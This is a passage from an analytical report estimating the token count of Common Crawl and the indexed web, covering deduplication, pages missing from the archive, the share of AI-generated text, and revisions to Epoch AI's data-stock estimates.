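It is harder to explain why WET text gives more than twice as many tokens as Resiliparse, because Resiliparse probably kept the menus too. Different tokenizers may account for much of the gap, and possibly also for the 1.8-fold difference between Gowtham and colleagues' two counts for Apex. Multiplying Resiliparse's 1,290 tokens per page by 1.8 gives about 2,300, much closer to the 2,824 from WET text. A total in bytes, about 715 trillion for the visible text in the updated archive, does not depend on the tokenizer.

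All these totals include identical texts at different addresses. Idahl and colleagues found that 31 percent of the web-page texts in a typical crawl of the German academic archive were captured more than once. Even if each was captured only twice, about 24 percent of the captures would be surplus copies. Removing the same share from Common Crawl would reduce 179 trillion tokens to about 136 trillion, if the copies were of average length. University sites may well have more or fewer copies than other sites, and a few of the German copies could be repeated fetches of a single address.

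### Comparison with large collections

RedPajama-V2 has 123.7 trillion tokens, close to the 130 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for Common Crawl. The match is mostly a coincidence. RedPajama-V2 includes repeated captures of the same pages, which raises its total, but it covers only five languages and leaves out menus, which lowers it.

We can check whether the numbers are compatible by roughly correcting for each difference. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Common Crawl's snapshots since 2019 average 2.74 billion captures. If the 84 snapshots in RedPajama-V2 are about as large, they contain about 230 billion captures, and the collection's 113.3 billion documents are about half of them. Extending the total to all languages then gives around 250 trillion tokens. Dividing that by 3.3 captures per URL leaves about 76 trillion.

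A total of 131 trillion implies that the processing software deleted about 42 percent of the visible text, which is plausible because removing boilerplate usually cuts text by about half. The correction assumes that pages are about the same length across languages and that long pages don't return more often than short ones. This check can't show that 131 trillion is accurate, but it would probably have exposed an error of several times in either direction.

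Counting repeated captures also raises the total for main text. The archive has 112.7 billion captures since 2019 with at least 500 characters of main text. At 1,000 to 1,090 tokens each, they contain about 113 to 123 trillion tokens. That is roughly twice the 60 trillion for all distinct URLs since 2008, even though it covers fewer years.

On a page about trends in training data, Epoch AI describes Common Crawl as containing "hundreds of trillions of words before filtering". At 0.8 words per token, its own estimate of 130 trillion tokens is only 104 trillion words. The 250 billion captures would hold about 350 trillion words, which fits the description much better.

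### Text on pages outside the archive

The total for the indexed web assumes that pages missing from Common Crawl are as long as those in it. Let $N$ be the number of pages in the index, $t$ the average tokens on a page in the archive, $s$ the share of the index that the archive holds, and $r$ the length of a missing page relative to an archived one. The total is

$$N t \,\bigl(s + (1-s)\,r\bigr)$$

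Index coverage gives an $s$ of 30 percent, but the true share could be as low as 10 percent after removing dead pages and pages that Google rejected. The table uses 250 billion pages and 1,750 tokens per archived page.

| Length of missing pages | Total if the archive holds 30% (trillions) | Total if it holds 10% (trillions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half | 284 | 241 |
| The same | 438 | 438 |
| Twice | 744 | 831 |

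Some evidence suggests that missing pages aren't much emptier than archived ones. In all six groups of sites in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, between 56 and 62 percent of captures have enough main text to study. The share is 61 percent for the best-linked sites and 56 percent for the least-linked. Common Crawl's preference for well-linked sites therefore has little effect on the share of nearly empty pages it collects. But this comparison covers only pages that CCBot captured, and a page with enough text to study could have 500 characters or 500,000.

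Very long pages make the relative length hard to guess. In the web pages that Idahl and colleagues extracted from the German archive, those of at least 2,048 tokens contain 81 percent of the tokens, and those of at least 131,072 tokens, about the length of a book, contain a quarter. A crawler that missed only a few enormous pages could therefore miss much of a site's text.

PDFs are a likely source of such documents in Google's index. They hold about 27 percent of the tokens in the German collection, and many of them are academic publications. Common Crawl has few PDFs, and often only the beginning of a long one. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) examined a collection of PDFs that Common Crawl had captured when its size limit was 1 mebibyte. The limit truncated 23 percent of the documents, which contained 63 percent of the text. The current limit of 5 mebibytes would still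 truncate 6 percent of the documents, which contain 30 percent of the text.

These percentages describe all the text in the affected documents, including any text that software could recover from the stored part. They also don't apply to HTML, because images and fonts take up much of a PDF. But they show that the share of documents affected can differ greatly from the share of text affected.

Ordinary web pages missing from Common Crawl are probably shorter than the archived ones, since the less popular pages in ClueWeb22 had less than half as much text as the more popular ones. PDFs and pages that load their text with scripts instead raise the average length of the missing pages. If the index has 250 billion pages and most of them are HTML, a total between 240 and 440 trillion tokens therefore seems more likely than one near 800 trillion.

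Allowing for missing pages also raises the share of the variance that comes from text per page. That share rises from 1 percent to about 19 percent if the range from half to twice the length is treated as a 95 percent interval and the archive holds 10 percent of the index. The upper end of the interval for the total is then about 19 times the lower end, up from 14 times. The number of pages is still the largest source of uncertainty.

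### Why AI text can't simply be subtracted

About 24 percent of the pages with usable text in the August 2026 snapshot contain text that a language model wrote or edited. Subtracting 24 percent from the updated total of 179 trillion tokens would remove 43 trillion, which is far too much. The snapshot covers only what was online in one month, while the total covers all snapshots, including pages that CCBot captured long before ChatGPT was released.

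Common Crawl adds about 8 billion new URLs a year, so roughly 30 billion of the 95 billion entered the archive after February 2023. If 24 percent of those contained AI text and none of the older ones did, 8 percent of the union would contain AI text. Excluding those pages would remove about 14 trillion tokens, assuming they are of average length.

The 8 percent figure is only an illustration. The AI share rose from around 2 percent in February 2023 to 11 percent in January 2025, and using the share at the time each URL entered the archive would roughly halve the result. But new URLs probably contain more AI text than a snapshot as a whole, which also includes many older pages, and correcting for that would raise the result. The published shares don't separate new URLs from revisits.

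The answer also depends on which version of a page the estimate includes. Suppose CCBot captured a page on a hotel's website in 2015 and again in 2026, after the owner had rewritten it with a language model. Keeping the latest capture adds AI text to the total, while keeping the earliest adds text written by a person.

The 24 percent figure also can't be applied to the 250 billion pages in Google's index without knowing which kinds of sites they come from. AI text appears on 27.5 percent of pages from the least-linked sites but only 11.6 percent of pages from the best-linked ones, and Google's index may have a different mix of these sites from Common Crawl's.

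A researcher could estimate the human-written part of the union by drawing a random sample of distinct URLs from the entire archive, choosing one capture of each by a fixed rule, and running an AI-text detector on the text. Weighting the pages by length would convert the result to a share of tokens, but that share would still include human writing on pages with some AI text.

### Later revisions

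The biggest published revision was to the estimated amount of text useful for training, not the raw amount. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Their 2024 study raised the estimate of the "effective" stock to 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

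Villalobos and colleagues give two reasons for the increase. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, which multiplied the estimate by five. Researchers had also found that developers could train on the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied it by another two to five. Together, the two factors would raise the estimate from 10 trillion to between 100 and 250 trillion, below the published 300 trillion.

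The effective stock can also be reconstructed from the raw total. Villalobos and colleagues believe that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without much harm to a model. Taking the geometric means of this range and of the two- to fivefold gain from repetition gives

$$510 \text{ trillion} \times 0.20 \times 3.16 \approx 322 \text{ trillion}$$

Only about 100 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens in the effective stock are distinct text. The rest represents the benefit of training on that text more than once. The effective stock is therefore not a downward revision of the raw stock of 510 trillion tokens.

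Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* repeats the estimate of about 500 trillion tokens for the indexed web, but describes it as the amount "after deduplication". The original calculation counted distinct URLs and made no correction for identical texts at different addresses, so the description is accurate only if deduplication means removing repeated captures of the same URL. If the indexed web had the same proportion of copies as the German archive, removing them would reduce the estimate to about 380 trillion tokens.

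The same article gives a range of 100 to 3,000 trillion tokens. The lower figure is for existing collections such as Common Crawl, and the higher one includes private data, so the range is not a wider interval for the indexed web.

No newer estimate of the raw stock seems to have replaced the one from 2024. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which lists the group's work on the subject, includes items from April to November 2026 on computing capacity, spending and robot production, but none on the supply of text.

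Villalobos and colleagues (2024) project their total forward by assuming that the indexed web's text grows by 0 to 10 percent a year. They treat the 24 percent growth of internet traffic in 2016 as an upper bound, because most traffic comes from people reading or watching things rather than writing. The number of internet users was growing by only 2 to 4 percent a year. They also consider how many new pages would be needed to replace broken links, which suggests growth of around 10 percent.

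At these rates, the total would go from 510 trillion tokens to between 510 and 617 trillion after two years, in 2026, with 562 trillion at the midpoint rate of 5 percent a year. Longer pages alone could account for most of the growth at the midpoint. If pages lengthen by 2 to 4 percent a year, the total would rise to between 531 and 552 trillion even if the number of pages in Google's index stayed the same.
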